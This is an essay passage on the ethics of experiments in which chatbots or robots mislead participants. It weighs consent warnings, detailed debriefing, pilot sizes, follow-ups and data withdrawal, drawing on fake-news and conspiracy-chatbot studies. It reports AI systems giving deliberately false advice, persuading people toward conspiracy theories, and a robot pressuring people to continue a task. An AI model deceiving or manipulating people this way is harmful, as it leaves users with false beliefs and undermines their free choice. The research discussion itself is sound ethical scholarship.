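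The consent form in Jones and colleagues' experiments mentioned deception, which gave people more of a choice about taking part. This probably made the experiments only slightly less realistic, since many people followed the assistant's false advice anyway, but it may have affected their answers about whether the assistant's errors were deliberate.

Costello and colleagues combined a warning with the most thorough correction of the five. They also asked for mock social media posts instead of real ones, which protected people outside the study from anything the participants might have published. But in the first three studies, only people who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory had the corrective conversation. In Study 1, nearly 12% of the model's claims against the theories were also clearly false, or about one and a half false claims per conversation. The paper describes no correction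 of these claims for the people who heard them, who may have left with a more accurate view of the theory but also with a few false beliefs supporting that view.

A general warning probably makes a study only slightly less realistic, since the one in *Just the Facts* made no detectable difference to persuasion. For the same reason, it may do little to protect people's beliefs. Its main benefit is that anyone who objects to hearing falsehoods can leave.

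### Whether debriefing works

The best evidence on debriefing comes from *Debriefing works* (Greene and Murphy, 2023), an experiment with fake news. In May 2020, the researchers recruited people through an Irish news website and showed them six short stories about COVID-19. Four were true, and two were picked at random from four that the researchers had invented. The invented stories claimed that a chemical in chilli peppers slowed the virus, that coffee drinkers had milder symptoms, that a drug company was hiding problems with its vaccine, and that the developers of Ireland's contact-tracing app had worked with Cambridge Analytica, a firm notorious for misusing Facebook data.

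Participants said whether they remembered the events in each story, how true they thought it was, and whether they intended to do things such as get vaccinated or download the app. The researchers then showed them the two invented stories again, explained that they had made them up, and gave them accurate information on each subject. They also asked for consent again, now that participants knew what the study was about.

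A week later, 1,547 people judged all four invented stories along with four true ones. Each person had already seen two of the invented stories and had them corrected in the debriefing, while the other two were new. The share of invented stories that people falsely remembered had fallen from 12% to 7.25%, and their average truth rating from 28.9 to 20.6 out of 100. Corrected stories got lower truth ratings (18.9) than new ones (22.1), so on average the debriefing more than cancelled any boost in belief from having read them before.

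The memory results were less reassuring. People were more likely to falsely remember a story if they had seen it the week before, even though the researchers excluded anyone who named the study as the source.

| Invented story | Falsely remembered when new | Falsely remembered after correction | Still believed after a second debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chilli peppers | 2.7% | 6.3% | 4.7% |
| Coffee | 4.5% | 9.8% | 7.2% |
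| Vaccine | 2.1% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Contact-tracing app | 10.5% | 14.2% | 21.6% |

Some of these people may have remembered the story from the experiment but forgotten where they had read it. After the second debriefing, between 18% and 25% of people, depending on the story, said they remembered it but didn't think it had happened. Such a memory is probably less harmful than a false belief, but it could become a problem if the person later forgets why she rejected the story.

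The last column of the table covers everyone who answered, regardless of which stories they had seen in the first session. More than a fifth still believed the story about the app moments after reading that it was false. It had also been the most convincing story in the first session, when about 28% of people believed it. Some may have distrusted the app for other reasons, but the result suggests that debriefing works worst on the falsehoods people find most plausible.

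The effects on planned behaviour were small to begin with. In the original study, the story about the app had reduced intentions to download it by about 5%. A week after the debriefing, people who had read a false story were no more likely to intend to act on it than people who hadn't. The only significant difference was in the opposite direction, with people who had read the coffee story intending to drink slightly less coffee.

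Everyone in the study was debriefed because Greene and Murphy were unwilling to leave people misinformed during a pandemic, so they can't show how much of the decline came from the debriefing and how much from forgetting. People also knew that the follow-up came from researchers who had fooled them before, which may explain why they were warier of the new invented stories too. Only 41% of the 4,228 people who completed the first session completed the second, and those who distrusted the researchers' explanation may have been less likely to return.

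Even so, the study supports detailed debriefing over debriefing that only explains a study's purpose. Greene and Murphy cite a review that found fewer than a quarter of misinformation papers from the preceding six years described a debriefing that addressed the specific falsehoods.

### From short stories to long conversations

Greene and Murphy conclude that researchers who debrief people carefully can study sensitive topics with a clear conscience, but this is too broad for experiments with chatbots. The stories Greene and Murphy invented were a few sentences long and convinced few people, so the debriefing had little false belief to correct. Fewer than 10% of participants thought the stories about chilli peppers, coffee or the vaccine were true. By comparison, in Costello and colleagues' first study, belief in the conspiracy theory averaged about 69 out of 100 after the misleading conversation.

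A conversation is also harder to correct than a fixed story. Greene and Murphy knew which two stories each person had read and could write the corrections in advance. A chatbot says something different to each participant, may repeat a false claim several times, and can build on what participants have told it about themselves. Participants may also come up with their own arguments, which a list of the chatbot's errors wouldn't include. A standard debriefing page can't address all of this. The second chatbot in Costello and colleagues' experiments could address more of it because it had the whole transcript, but it too was more likely to address the first chatbot's claims than the participant's own reasoning.

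The fake-news study has the advantage of a one-week delay. No published experiment with a misleading chatbot appears to have included a follow-up after the correction.

### The problem of finding out

Misleading participants for half an hour is fairly easy to justify if the correction works, but if it fails, they go home with false beliefs. Ethics boards have to decide whether corrections work before a study begins, even though researchers can find out only by misleading people.

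Researchers can learn a good deal about corrections without deceiving anyone, by correcting false beliefs that people already hold, as in the 2024 study of conspiracy believers. Such studies don't establish how well corrections work on beliefs that a chatbot has just created, but they can rule out the worst corrections before anyone uses them in a debriefing.

Researchers can pilot the debriefing on a small group. If they mislead and debrief 30 people and none still believes the falsehood a week later, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below about 1%, they would need no failures among 300 people. A small pilot can therefore catch frequent failures but not rare ones. Rare failures matter much more when the falsehood is about medicines than when it is about balloons.

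For this reason, many researchers choose claims of low consequence. Jones and colleagues, for example, used physics questions, and few people will suffer from being wrong about a helium balloon. Drew's claims are less clearly harmless. Someone with insomnia who keeps believing that she should stay in bed when she can't sleep might well act on that belief every night. But results from studies of harmless claims may not apply to beliefs people care about. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that by avoiding high-stakes topics they may have underestimated how much manipulation affects people.

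A later follow-up would measure the remaining harm and allow a second correction. But it can only help participants who reply, and those who have stopped trusting the researchers may be among the least likely to. The researchers also need a way to contact participants, which makes it harder to keep the collection of personal information to a minimum. Recruitment platforms such as Prolific partly solve this problem because researchers can send messages through them without learning anyone's name.

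Letting people withdraw their data gives them some control over how researchers use their behaviour while deceived, but it doesn't help anyone who still believes the falsehood. It can also distort the results if the people who were most badly misled are the most likely to withdraw. Researchers should accept this risk, which they can limit by reporting how many people withdrew from each group. Where possible, withdrawal should also happen before publication, because nobody can recall copies of the data that others have already downloaded. Shen and colleagues, for example, share their anonymised conversations with other researchers.

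### Whether anyone can consent to a social robot

All these safeguards assume that people can give meaningful consent. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, doubt this for social robots, which use faces, gestures and speech to get people to respond to them as they would to a living being. In their view, informed consent requires that a person receive accurate information, take it in and be free to act on it.

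Social robots interfere with both a participant's understanding and her freedom to choose. A robot's smile doesn't express friendliness, but a person can know this and still respond as if it did. A robot may also close its eyes while its camera, located elsewhere, stays on. Pressure from a robot can be hard to resist even when a person knows she is free to leave. In one experiment, people could stop a dull task whenever they liked, but almost half continued when a robot urged them to.

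Berzuk and colleagues compare the makers of social robots to businesses that serve alcohol, which have a duty under Canadian law to protect customers whose judgement they have helped to impair. They recommend that designers make the deception as transparent as possible and avoid deceiving people about anything that would affect their decision to take part. They don't conclude that nobody should build social robots.

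Berzuk and colleagues' argument is strongest for children and for people with dementia, who may not understand what a robot is even after a careful explanation. It is weaker for the adults in most chatbot experiments, partly because it relies on evidence that people react more strongly to a physical robot than to a character on a screen. Physical presence also doesn't always make a machine more influential. Bethel and colleagues' robot had no detectable effect on what witnesses remembered.

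A patient can consent to an anaesthetic without being able to stay awake through it, as long as she knows what it will do to her. The argument is therefore also mistaken in treating the inability to resist an influence as a reason to doubt consent. But the consent forms in these studies don't give participants enough information, because they mention that some information may be false or missing but not how strongly it is likely to affect people. Researchers who repeat the conspiracy experiment could tell participants that in an earlier study, talking to a similar chatbot raised people's belief in a false theory by 14 points out of 100 and left them trusting AI more. Participants might be just as easy to persuade after reading this, but they would better understand what they were agreeing to.
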